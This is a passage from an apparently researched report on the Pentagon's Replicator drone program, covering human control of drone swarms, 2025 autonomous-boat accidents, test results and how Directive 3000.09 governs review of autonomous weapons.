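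If a pilot steers almost all the way to the target, "on the loop" understates the pilot's role. The phrase fits the end of some flights better, because a few of the companies used software that recognised the target over the last 100 metres, which takes less than four seconds at 100 km/h. Metz also said that the next trials, planned for August, would push companies towards drones that the pilot does not have to fly constantly. Operators could then do much less in each attack and still be described accurately as "on the loop".

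Later in the hearing, Senator Mark Kelly put the question more precisely to Major General Steven Marks, who had succeeded Donovan at DAWG. Kelly asked whether a person must make the final decision to strike, or whether a system can attack by itself once someone has activated it. Marks answered that any system the department buys, and any commander who uses it, must comply with the law of armed conflict. Kelly was not sure that this law had dealt with the issue.

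Marks's answer matters more for Replicator than Metz's, because Marks ran the body that had taken over the initiative. He had already declined to discuss one particular drone in public, but Kelly was asking about autonomous weapons in general. Marks could have said that a person always decides, but he did not. The department's public position therefore allowed for software to decide, though this doesn't show that the department planned to let it.

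### No published doctrine

The Pentagon has published no doctrine, the armed forces' guidance on how to fight, for directing Replicator's drones as a group. In November 2024 Doug Beck, DIU's director, said that Replicator was developing its doctrine, training and concepts of operation at the same time as the drones and software, according to Defense One.

That work was still unfinished long after Replicator's deadline. Marks told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026 that the operators testing DAWG's systems "will develop the doctrine" for using them, and that the services would then have to train the larger force. Swarm Forge, the Pentagon's 2026 program for testing swarms, asked companies and troops to develop tactics along with the software. Each swarm in its summer event needed at least four aircraft, according to DefenseScoop (2026). That minimum is far below the hundreds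 that DIU wanted on one ACT screen.

In September 2026 the Navy created a centre to work out how it would use uncrewed systems in future battles (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). At the start of December the Pentagon was still setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

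No doctrine has been published, so outsiders cannot tell how much freedom an operator may give the software. Classified guidance may well exist, and units that received drones must have had some instructions. In the beach example, someone must have the authority to move the edge of the ferry lane once the munitions are in the air, and someone must decide in advance whether a munition that loses contact should continue its mission or abort. These choices determine how much control a person has, and software cannot make them.

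### Whether the person is still in control

Supporters of group command can point out that it resembles the way officers already command people. An officer who orders a platoon to hold a road does not approve each shot, but is still in command of what the platoon does. Donovan made the same comparison when he said the software should let humans "work the way they already command".

Group command can also improve an operator's judgement. An operator steering a single munition sees a small patch of sea through its camera, while one watching the whole group on a map may notice a ferry approaching and move the limits before any munition reaches it. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps run the Pentagon's drone programs, said that the Orchestrator "places the operator at the center" and reduces workload, according to Newsroom America. The statement is promotional, but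 the point about workload is reasonable.

The comparison with a platoon is weaker for individual targets. A soldier who sees that a landing craft's crew is trying to surrender can hold fire even if the order did not mention surrender. Software will hold fire only if its designers foresaw a surrender and it can recognise one. The operator keeps a good deal of control over what the group sets out to do, but perhaps not over what happens at each target.

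Critics think human control becomes nominal. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, a commentary on the successor program, argues that keeping a human in the loop for thousands of simultaneous systems is "a mathematical impossibility". The arithmetic does not support this. If each approval takes 20 seconds, a staff of 34 could approve 1,000 strikes in ten minutes, as long as the strikes are spread out and the video arrives.

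The criticism is much stronger against a system in which attacks go ahead unless somebody objects. If one supervisor watches 100 attacks in ten minutes and needs 20 seconds to examine each, the supervisor can examine only 30, and the other 70 go ahead unexamined. Even with an operator always on duty, a shortage of staff delays attacks when approval is compulsory but lets them through when the operator has only a veto.

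Even compulsory approval can become a formality. An operator who sees 50 correct recommendations in a row may look less carefully at the next one. The operator also depends on the software for information, so if it has mistaken a ferry for a landing craft, the map shows a landing craft and the attack appears to be within the limits. Live video gives the approver a chance to catch the mistake if the picture is clear and 20 seconds is enough.

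Jamming makes the choice harder, because DIU wanted ACT to work when communications failed. If every strike needs approval, the enemy can stop the attack by jamming the munitions' radio link. Allowing the software to continue within limits set beforehand keeps the attack going, but an operator who loses contact cannot call it off and has no control beyond those limits.

Much depends on how narrow those limits are. MeriTalk reports that Swarm Forge was meant to keep autonomous systems under "meaningful human command". An order to attack landing craft in a closed area of sea for two hours could meet that standard even without a radio link, because the operator can foresee fairly well what the software will hit. The same order probably could not meet it in a busy harbour, where the commander could be answerable for deaths on a ferry that no one had chosen to attack.

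Saving staff is a poor reason to stop approving each strike, since four approvers are few compared with the soldiers who launch the munitions. Jamming and attacks that arrive all at once are better military reasons, but they also give an operator the least chance to correct a mistake.

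## What happened when the software and boats were tested

The Pentagon has not published test results for ACT or ORIENT. Most public accounts of failures come from reporters' anonymous sources, and most accounts of successes come from the companies that make the software. The best-documented events are two boat accidents in California in the summer of 2025, shortly before Replicator's deadline.

### Two accidents with boats

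The first accident happened at about 3:28 p.m. on 23 June in the Channel Islands Harbor Marina, north-west of Los Angeles. A support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of the harbour for a Navy test when the uncrewed boat's engine came on. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, and the captain fell into the water. The Navy stopped the test early and called the Coast Guard and harbour patrol, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

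A Navy spokesperson said a preliminary investigation had found that the boat received "an inadvertent command" to turn on its engine. The spokesperson did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the mistake was human or technical, and would not confirm that the boat was one of BlackSea's GARCs. Four people later told Reuters that it was an autonomous BlackSea boat.

The second accident came a few weeks later, in July, during a separate Navy test off the California coast meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported on 20 August that Saronic had built one boat and BlackSea the other, but did not say which had stalled. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows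 Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a black boat approaching a motionless grey one at high speed and hitting a wave before riding up over the grey one.

Neither account says that Replicator paid for these boats, although DIU had acquired technology for the tests. That September, The Wall Street Journal linked the boats to Replicator more firmly, citing sources who described the purchase of hundreds of GARCs as one of the initiative's mistakes.

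### The August exercise and Project Kahuna

In August 2025, the month of the deadline, an exercise in California was supposed to showcase technology that Replicator had acquired. Donovan, who was taking over the program, attended part of it. Participants told the Journal that a BlackSea boat's rudder failed and the boat drifted away. An Anduril aircraft launched late because of a possible problem with the launch tubes. The software on several boats also misidentified objects or failed to identify them.

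The Journal's sources also described Project Kahuna, a 2024 exercise in the Pacific in which Anduril's software connected drones from different manufacturers. The drones struggled at times to coordinate and to carry out tasks when the operator could not see them, though they apparently coordinated properly at other times. ACT was meant to connect different makers' drones, so this is the most relevant of the reported failures. But it is not clear whether the exercise came before or after Anduril won its ACT contract in November 2024.

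### Where the faults lay

These incidents involved several kinds of failure, and only some of them concern the shared software:

| Incident | Likeliest source of the trouble | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Capsized support boat, June 2025 | An unintended engine command and unsafe towing | Whether a person or a program sent the command |
| Collision, July 2025 | A software fault on one boat; the other did not avoid it | Whose software controlled each boat |
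| Drifting boat, August 2025 | The vehicle's rudder | Whether the rudder broke or its controls failed |
| Late aircraft launch, August 2025 | The launch tubes | Whether the tubes were actually faulty |
| Misidentified objects, August 2025 | Recognition software on the boats | Which company supplied it |
| Poor coordination, Project Kahuna, 2024 | The shared software or the radio links | Which of the two |

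A person with direct knowledge of the two boat accidents told Reuters that both resulted from a combination of software failures and human error. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and "external autonomous software". The onboard system runs the engine and rudder, while the external software, often from another company, sets the boat's course. Two programs that each work correctly alone can still cause an accident together if, for example, one sends a test signal that the other processes as a command to start the engine. Adapters between different companies' products are meant to prevent such errors.

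The human errors are easier to see. In June, the crew towed a boat whose engine could still respond to commands. A physical cut-off switch would probably have prevented the accident, no matter who sent the command. In July, at least one boat kept moving at speed while officials worked on another boat in its path. The Navy had halted activity and added safety procedures after the June accident, but the July collision happened in a different test, where those procedures may not have applied.

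Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found a wider organisational problem in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026). Navy officials said that the lack of formal responsibilities for autonomous systems continued to cause inefficiency and confusion. GAO also found that experiments were helping the Navy work out how to use the machines and what to buy. GAO finished its work in March 2025, before the accidents, and most of the detail remains classified.

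An emergency stop might have helped in July. L3Harris built one into AMORPHOUS, its ACT product. Defense One's *L3 unveils new low-bandwidth, high-autonomy drone swarm tech* (2025) quotes Toby Magsig, who runs the company's autonomous software business, calling it proof that "the human is always in control". But the stop only works if the operator notices the danger in time and has a working radio link. At 35 knots, the sprint speed DIU wanted, a boat covers 180 metres in ten seconds. Stopping only one boat can also make things worse by leaving an obstacle in the way of the others.

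### Whether DIU paused the ACT contract

After the collision, DIU indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, two people told Reuters. L3Harris supplied software that controlled some of the vessels, but Reuters did not report that it controlled either of the boats that collided. Reuters also did not give the collision as the reason for the pause, although Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* later did.

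The paused contract may well have been L3Harris's ACT contract. Defense Daily's *L3Harris Details AMORPHOUS Autonomy Solution To Control ‘Thousands’ Of Unmanned Assets* confirms that AMORPHOUS was the company's entry for ACT. That work was still under way in summer 2025, since its current phase ran until August.

However, Magsig also said that L3Harris was "on multiple contracts" for AMORPHOUS, and DIU could have bought other boat software from the company. DIU never disclosed the value of the ACT contracts, so the $20 million figure doesn't show which contract was paused. Responsible Statecraft treats the paused contract as separate from L3Harris's work for Replicator, but gives no source for this. L3Harris referred Reuters to DIU, which declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the pause. ACT is the most likely candidate, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

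If the paused contract was ACT, L3Harris probably lost little of the current phase, which was almost over. The greater loss would have been the work due to follow. In April, L3Harris's Jon Rambeau had expected further joint development with DIU after the first basic version, according to Janes. Magsig responded to news of the pause by saying that L3Harris stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its software.

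### What the Journal found, and how officials replied

The Journal's report of 26 September also cited sources who said that some of Replicator's systems were unreliable, and that others were too expensive or too slow to build for the military to buy enough of them. The sources said the Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different companies as they worked together to find and perhaps strike a target.

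Two later accounts made these findings sound more sweeping without adding much independent evidence. DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025) described "widespread technical failures", and a Defense One commentary said flatly that Replicator had failed to procure software able to command massive swarms.

Many of the problems began before the tests. Of the dozen or so systems Replicator acquired, three were unfinished or only a concept when officials selected them, according to the Journal's sources. Some of these people said DIU had not rigorously tested vehicles and software before acquiring them. They also said Navy officers had pushed for the GARC without clearly understanding its technical limits, and that its designers had not intended it for complex, long-range missions in the Pacific. Yet boats were supposed to be Replicator's best answer to doubts about range.

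The military then changed the boats' software repeatedly, which raised costs and caused more setbacks. Each change can introduce new communication errors between the onboard and external programs, so engineers have to repeat many of the tests.

An analysis from an Army intelligence centre suggested that the Switchblade 600 would be vulnerable where an enemy was jamming communications. AeroVironment replied that it had greatly improved the munition after years of work in Ukraine. But the Army declined to buy the newer models for Replicator because they would have caused delays, the Journal's sources said. The deadline seems to have led the Army to accept a weapon less suited to a war with China, where officials expected heavy jamming.

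Cost was a problem for the boats too. Reuters reported that an American autonomous boat could cost as much as a few million dollars, compared with about $250,000 for the mostly remote-controlled boats that Ukraine was using. Replicator's first-year budget of $500 million would have bought only 250 boats at $2 million each. The American boats were meant for a harder task, moving in swarms without a person commanding each one.

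Some people involved in Replicator blamed the armed services for insisting on systems that weren't ready, while others thought setbacks were normal in a fast-moving program. Hicks told the Journal that Replicator had been on track when she left in January. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, conceded that the program could have gone better but said that "very, very good things" had come from it.

Some participants in the August exercise called it a success and said mishaps were to be expected. They have a point, because engineers run tests to find faults, and a collision between two empty boats off California is far better than a swarm failing in a war. The argument is weaker for boats the military had already bought by the hundred. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, the think tank that publishes Responsible Statecraft, thought the real question was how to test new technologies adequately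 before buying them in bulk.

T.S. Allen, the former director of Replicator 1, described the software more favourably at an online seminar on 21 August 2025, the day after Reuters published its report. According to MeriTalk, he said the software and "integrated enablers" had changed how the department manages data for autonomous systems, and that the changes would "pay off for years".

Allen could be right about this even if the swarm software performed poorly. If every new drone had to report its position and fuel in the same format, for example, later software would be easier to connect. But his published remarks include no example of what had changed, and he was assessing a program he had run. Better data handling also doesn't show that large numbers of drones can coordinate. Allen said the Navy's new boats had software that let them operate in swarms and communicate across platforms,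 but this describes their design, and the collision a few weeks earlier is a reason to doubt how well the software worked at sea.

### How many vehicles worked together

L3Harris appears to have published the largest figure for a live test by an ACT company. In February 2025, company officials said they had tested AMORPHOUS with a "double-digit" number of real vehicles, according to DefenseScoop's *L3Harris unveils plan to control thousands of autonomous systems simultaneously*. They said the underlying architecture, but not AMORPHOUS itself, had passed a stress test with more than 100 vehicles. It is unclear whether all of those were real.

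L3Harris says, and Seapower (2025) also reports, that a single operator controlled several types of vehicle in more than one domain during government-managed tests. The operator might mark out an area to search, and the vehicles would "bid" for parts of it based on their locations. The operator could see what the vehicles would do before they did it. To save bandwidth, L3Harris kept the exchange between the operator and the swarm to about the size of a text message. This makes control easier over a poor link, but leaves little room for the live video that a person would want before approving a strike.

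In the table, a dash marks a missing detail.

| Test | Vehicles working together | Makers | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril and the Pacific Fleet, before November 2024 | More than a dozen systems and data feeds | – | Lattice |
| Project Kahuna, 2024 | – | Several | Anduril's software |
| L3Harris tests, by February 2025 | 10 to 99 | – | One operator, using AMORPHOUS |
| Collision test, July 2025 | At least 2 | At least 2 | – |
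| Swarm Forge, summer 2026 | At least 4 required in each swarm | – | – |
| Orchestrator challenge, 2026 | – | – | One operator (the aim) |

No public test comes close to the scale DIU wanted, which was hundreds of vehicles, or at least 200. L3Harris had controlled fewer than 100. Rambeau hoped to demonstrate control of more than 100 by August 2025, but no published result shows that L3Harris did so. Viasat's exercise in Australia is not comparable because it tested a network, not software that gives vehicles their tasks.

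A successful test with a few dozen vehicles is limited evidence of how a thousand would perform, partly because breakdowns become routine in a large group. If each boat has an independent 1 percent chance of stalling during a mission, the chance that at least one of ten boats stalls is about 10 percent. With 99 boats it is 63 percent, and with 1,000 it is almost certain, with ten stalled boats on average. A crew can stop a small demonstration to repair a boat, but at full scale the software has to steer the other boats around the stalled ones and reassign their tasks without waiting for help.

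L3Harris expected to test larger groups partly by simulation, because enough vehicles and a big enough test range are hard to get. Simulations can show whether a thousand copies of the software will agree on a plan. They are less useful for finding problems nobody thought to include, such as a boat that starts its engine while under tow.

The Pentagon continued testing after Replicator's deadline. According to the Defense One commentary, Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said DAWG was live-testing "orchestration tools for autonomy". The commentary does not give the number of vehicles involved. The Orchestrator challenge had produced no public results by November 2026, according to Newsroom America. Larger tests may have taken place in secret.

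More than a year after Replicator's deadline, the Army was still trying to get different companies' machines to communicate. In an initiative called Operation Jailbreak, it asked defence companies to hack into one another's autonomous systems so that the machines could exchange information, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy*.

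## Review under Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's internal rule for finding faults, such as a boat misidentifying objects, before troops receive an armed system, and for deciding how much of an attack to leave to software. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), the version that applied to Replicator, took effect on 25 January 2023 with Hicks's approval, seven months before she announced the initiative.

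The directive sets design and testing standards for weapons with autonomous functions, and requires senior officials to approve some of those that can choose targets by themselves. It does not ban any type of weapon. Breaking Defense reported that experts saw the 2023 text as a clarification of the 2012 rules, with no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider push to speed up military use of AI. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The 2023 version was in effect from Replicator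 1's announcement to its deadline.

### Who selects the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select targets by itself once activated. The definition expressly includes weapons that a supervisor "on the loop" can watch and override, so such supervision does not make a weapon semi-autonomous.

A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target, but the operator must decide what to attack.

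The operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, but the group must be a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A type of target, even a single model of tank, doesn't qualify. An operator who orders an attack on six landing craft visible on the screen has selected a group, but an order to attack any landing craft that turns up leaves the selection to software.

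### How much human judgement

Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where and when to release the weapons and what they may hit.

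The directive leaves the required level of human attention open because the need varies. A crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to act and can be fairly sure that anything approaching at that speed is hostile, while a drone searching a town for one vehicle needs much closer attention. But without a fixed minimum, reviewers have no clear point at which they must reject a weapon.

Other requirements make the standard somewhat more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. In the earlier example of munitions sent against landing craft between 4 and 6 a.m., a munition still searching at 6 must stop unless an operator extends the time. If jamming has cut its link to the operator, it must stop.

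The controls must also show trained operators which actions they perform and which the system will perform, report the system's status, and give clear steps for switching functions on and off. These requirements are harder to meet on a screen for hundreds of vehicles. An operator can easily follow the status of one munition, but an operator with 200 needs the software to select which changes to show.

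### Testing

The testing rules cover semi-autonomous weapons too and apply however the department buys a weapon, so Replicator's fast contracts gave no exemption. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and check that the software can withstand cyberattack. They must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only when the parts interact. For a group of munitions, they would have to test the group together, because some faults, such as two munitions repeatedly handing the same target back and forth, cannot occur when one flies alone.

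Testing continues after the first operational trials. If engineers change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work and must look for new ways the system can behave.

The Wall Street Journal's sources said DIU bought vehicles and software without rigorous tests. If so, that alone would not break the directive, which requires the senior review before fielding rather than before purchase. If Replicator's boats were armed, their repeated software changes would have required repeated testing, but the directive does not cover unarmed boats.

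### Two senior reviews

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories before formal development and again before fielding. At each stage, any one official can block the weapon by refusing approval.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
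| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Controls, training and doctrine have demonstrated it |
| Risk of failure | The design minimises it and accounts for risks to non-targets | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | A plan exists | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
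| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Full legal review complete |

A working group with lawyers, testers and military planners supports the reviewers and, if a service asks, will tell it whether a weapon needs review. The services are responsible for submitting their own weapons, so a service that wrongly considers a weapon exempt may never submit it. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called for more clarity about who decides when a review is necessary.

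Replicator's purchases don't fit this sequence well. For smaller programs, formal development begins after a preliminary design review, and a company selling a finished product may have passed that point years before the Pentagon became a customer. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. This suggests that a finished autonomous weapon would need only the fielding review, although the directive doesn't state this explicitly.

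In the directive, "fielding" means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use. It excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The Marines received the Altius-600 partly for experiments, so if some of those munitions had an autonomous mode, the Marines could have experimented with them before the fielding review. Those munitions would not then have counted as fielded under the directive, even if the department counted them toward Replicator's total.

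The requirement for doctrine would have been especially hard to meet, since the Pentagon had published none for directing Replicator's drones as a group. An autonomous swarm would have had trouble passing the fielding review by August 2025 unless classified doctrine was much more developed.

### Exemptions and waivers

Four categories of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their designers intend them to act autonomously;
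- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning military equipment rather than people. They match Admiral Paparo's distinction between stopping missiles and attacking an enemy. Some of the counter-drone equipment in Replicator's first tranche could have qualified for an exemption.

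Whether a machine needs senior review can depend on its job. If an uncrewed boat has a gun that automatically shoots down drones attacking it, with an operator supervising, the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles probably covers it. If the boat's software also selects fleeing vessels to fire at, the boat needs the review. DIU's request for boats that could "interdict" an escaping vessel doesn't make clear which rules would apply.

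Officials are supposed to record why a weapon falls into an exempt category, before formal development and again before fielding. These records should therefore exist for Replicator's semi-autonomous weapons, but the department has not published any.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The request must come from the vice chairman or one of the under secretaries who act as reviewers. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the senior reviews and their checklists. The standard on human judgement, the testing rules and the services' duty to conduct a legal review are in other parts of the directive and still apply. A weapon whose senior reviews are waived should therefore undergo the same tests, but the senior officials do not have to verify the results.

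### Four cases

None of Replicator's public documents classifies its systems under the directive. This is how the text appears to apply to four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Classification | Senior review? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed scout drone | Outside the directive | No | Someone arms it, or connects it so that it directs a weapon |
| Switchblade 600 whose operator picks the target | Semi-autonomous | No | An added mode in which software picks the target |
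| Group whose software reassigns munitions among approved targets | Probably semi-autonomous | Probably not | Software adds targets, or mistakes another vehicle for an approved one |
| Group that finds and strikes a given type of target | Autonomous | Yes, unless waived | The operator selects a particular group of targets, or a defensive exemption applies |

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, even ones that fly themselves, so a C-100 scout drone that only sends video needs no review as a weapon. But soldiers can change the payload of a Ghost-X quickly, and adding an explosive would bring it within the rules. A scout is harder to classify if its software identifies a tank and sends the location straight to a munition that attacks, because the scout carries no weapon but the two machines together select and engage a target.

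The Switchblade 600 counts as semi-autonomous because the operator selects the target, and the directive expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to steer itself to the target afterwards. The operator's ability to call off the attack doesn't affect the classification, because it comes after the selection. The Block 2 version's ability to recognise vehicles doesn't affect it either, as long as it only labels them for the operator.

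A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the senior review, even if soldiers expect to use the autonomous one rarely. The requirement is less clear for a weapon that could operate autonomously but that the military intends to use only under an operator's direction. The directive's definition depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, and its flow chart exempts a weapon "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that some weapons capable of full autonomy are already in service as semi-autonomous systems because of doctrine and policy alone.

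That barrier is weak if changing a setting is enough to unlock the other mode. The directive forbids commanders from using or modifying a weapon in ways that require senior approval unless they get it. A commander who unlocked the mode without that approval would break the rules, but the reviewers would never have examined how the weapon behaves in that mode.

An operator might approve 50 vehicles as targets and let software decide which of 100 munitions attacks each one, changing the plan as the enemy shoots munitions down. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to rank selected targets and time its attacks. It doesn't mention dividing targets among munitions, but this seems to be the same sort of decision, since the operator has still chosen everything the munitions may hit.

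A munition may find the wrong target if the intended one has moved. A tank travelling at up to 30 km/h can be anywhere within 1 km of its last known position after two minutes, an area of about 3 square kilometres. After 20 minutes the radius is 10 km and the area is 314 square kilometres. If ten other tanks of the same model are spread evenly over the larger area, the smaller one contains only 0.1 of them on average, so a munition that finds a tank there has probably found the right one. In the larger area, the munition has 11 candidates. If it can't tell them apart and attacks the nearest, the software has in effect selected the target.

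The directive deals with a similar problem in "fire and forget" missiles, which search for a target after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if troops use them in ways that maximise the chance that they will detect only targets the operator selected. For a group of munitions, this would mean keeping the target's position up to date or having the operator approve the target again after a delay. The directive sets no time limit or minimum probability, so officials have to judge when an approval is too old.

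An order to attack landing craft in a patch of sea specifies a class of target, so the group of drones that carries it out is an autonomous weapon. Limiting the attack to a small area and two hours may help satisfy the human-judgement standard, but neither those limits nor an operator's veto makes the weapon semi-autonomous.

Small changes in the order can still change the classification. An operator who sees a flotilla of 30 landing craft on radar and orders an attack on it has selected a specific target group, so the munitions may be semi-autonomous even if software chooses which craft each one hits. But they must not attack a second flotilla that arrives later, even if its craft look identical. This distinction makes sense legally, but it is hard to make with a munition's camera.

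A lawyer might also argue that the munitions are defending a garrison behind the beach against a massed attack, which would make them exempt from review if an operator supervises them. That would stretch the directive's phrase "local defense", because a Switchblade can attack targets 40 km away. The argument would be stronger for munitions that circle directly above the base.

### What officials said about Replicator

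Officials promised to follow the department's policies but did not say how those policies applied to any Replicator weapon. Hicks said at a press briefing in November 2023 that a human was always responsible for the use of force. Her statement is compatible with autonomous weapons, because a commander who releases munitions to hunt for landing craft is responsible for the attack even though software selects each craft.

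A Pentagon spokesperson described the process more explicitly in an email that September, writing that the department was always checking which reviews potential systems needed before development and fielding, but that it could not comment on any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Horowitz, the official who had helped judge whether Replicator was feasible, had said something similar over the summer.

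*Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023), published on 26 November, reports that when the Associated Press asked again, a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment. Officials insisted that humans would always be in control, but experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to reduce people to supervisors, especially in swarms. A weapon can still be autonomous under the directive when a supervisor is in control in the officials' sense.

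Fourteen civil society groups then asked for a direct answer in a joint letter in March 2024. Public Citizen, one of the signatories, said the Pentagon declined to reply.

The department has not published a senior review, approval or waiver for any Replicator system. That is only weak evidence that none took place, because the department had disclosed little about such reviews for years. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon publicly known to have gone through the process. An official again declined to discuss individual weapons at a briefing for civil society in January 2023.

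The simplest explanation for the Switchblade 600 is that it had no senior review because it did not need one. The scout drones also fall outside the review as long as they are unarmed. Klare's description of Hicks's plan as a call for vast numbers of autonomous weapons controlled by AI is too broad under the directive's definition. But the classified long-range weapons and the shared software are the parts of Replicator most likely to have needed the review. The department has not said how those weapons select targets, and public descriptions of the software do not specify whether a person must approve each target.

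Even if the department classified every Replicator weapon correctly under the directive, its secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether the program needed no senior review, went through it in secret or received a waiver. The department could have said that all the weapons were semi-autonomous without revealing their range, number or maker. It might reasonably have feared that this would help China plan its defences, since an enemy who knows that every strike needs a person's approval has more reason to jam the radio links.

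### The same people on both sides

Hicks had launched Replicator and approved its systems, and could waive the senior reviews. Grady co-chaired the committee that oversaw the initiative, and as vice chairman he had to approve any autonomous weapon at both stages. Each therefore had an interest in getting weapons to troops by August 2025 and a duty to stop or delay any that weren't ready.

Other reviewers also had ties to Replicator. The directive tells the services to send review requests to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz directed in the summer of 2023 while he was advising on Replicator. William LaPlante, the under secretary for acquisition, would have had to approve any autonomous weapon before it was fielded. Replicator drew on the methods of an earlier project he had led, which, according to Hicks and Sherman, brought selected programs into service two to four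 years sooner.

The under secretaries also worked for Hicks. An under secretary who refused to approve a Replicator weapon would have been blocking her best-known project shortly before a deadline she had publicly announced. Hicks could not start a waiver herself because one of the reviewers had to request it, but most of the reviewers were her subordinates.

The worry is that the review arrangement gave people who wanted the program to succeed most of the power to decide whether its weapons were ready. There is no public evidence that any of them approved an unsafe weapon or that anyone requested a waiver.

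Hicks and Sherman defend this way of working in general terms, though they don't discuss the directive. They argue that programs often stall because many offices can block them but no single office can approve them. They say that if senior leaders meet and settle their concerns together, each can still get what their office needs before agreeing. Hicks had also defended the approach in August 2024, when she said that running steps in parallel did not mean building weapons before their designs were finished.

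The defence is sound when it comes to waiting time. Suppose three offices each leave a file in a queue for two weeks and then study it for one. In sequence they take nine weeks. If they all start at once they take three, and each still spends a full week on the file. But if their leader wants an answer in three days, they have to shorten the study as well as the wait. Realistic tests also take time, and the reviewers need the results before they can approve fielding.

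Senior involvement may have helped, because Hicks had approved the directive herself and presumably knew which weapons would require a senior review. She could therefore favor weapons that clearly didn't. The Switchblade fits that approach. Still, a reviewer from outside the initiative would have made the decisions easier to trust, particularly for waivers, which bypass the normal checks.

The overlap continued after Hicks left in January 2025. A year later, Hegseth put the chief technology officer in charge of innovation. That officer is also the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

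### What the department must tell Congress

Congress has gradually required more information about these decisions. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department has approved and deployed. The act for fiscal 2026 also requires the department to notify Congress of waivers.

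Neither of these laws would have required Hicks to tell Congress promptly if she had granted a waiver in 2024. She had approved both Replicator tranches by that summer, before the reporting requirement became law in December 2024. The waiver requirement followed in December 2025, after Replicator's deadline. The department may have told members about any waiver in its classified briefings.

The reports also depend on how the department classifies its weapons. If officials decide that a group of munitions is semi-autonomous, it does not belong in a report on autonomous weapons, and Congress may never learn that the decision was close. Requiring the department to list such decisions for swarms would let lawmakers question the least clear cases. The department should already have the records, since the directive requires officials to document exemptions.

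In 2026 lawmakers began to argue about the rules themselves. Senator Kelly, who had questioned General Marks in March, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The House Armed Services Committee preferred to have the Pentagon update its directive with many of the same issues in mind. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the House text as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon, and the Senate rules' path through Congress as uncertain.

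The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, while a law would bind Hegseth and his successors until Congress changed it. But a law with precise definitions could go out of date faster than Congress can amend it.

### Whether the directive can govern a swarm

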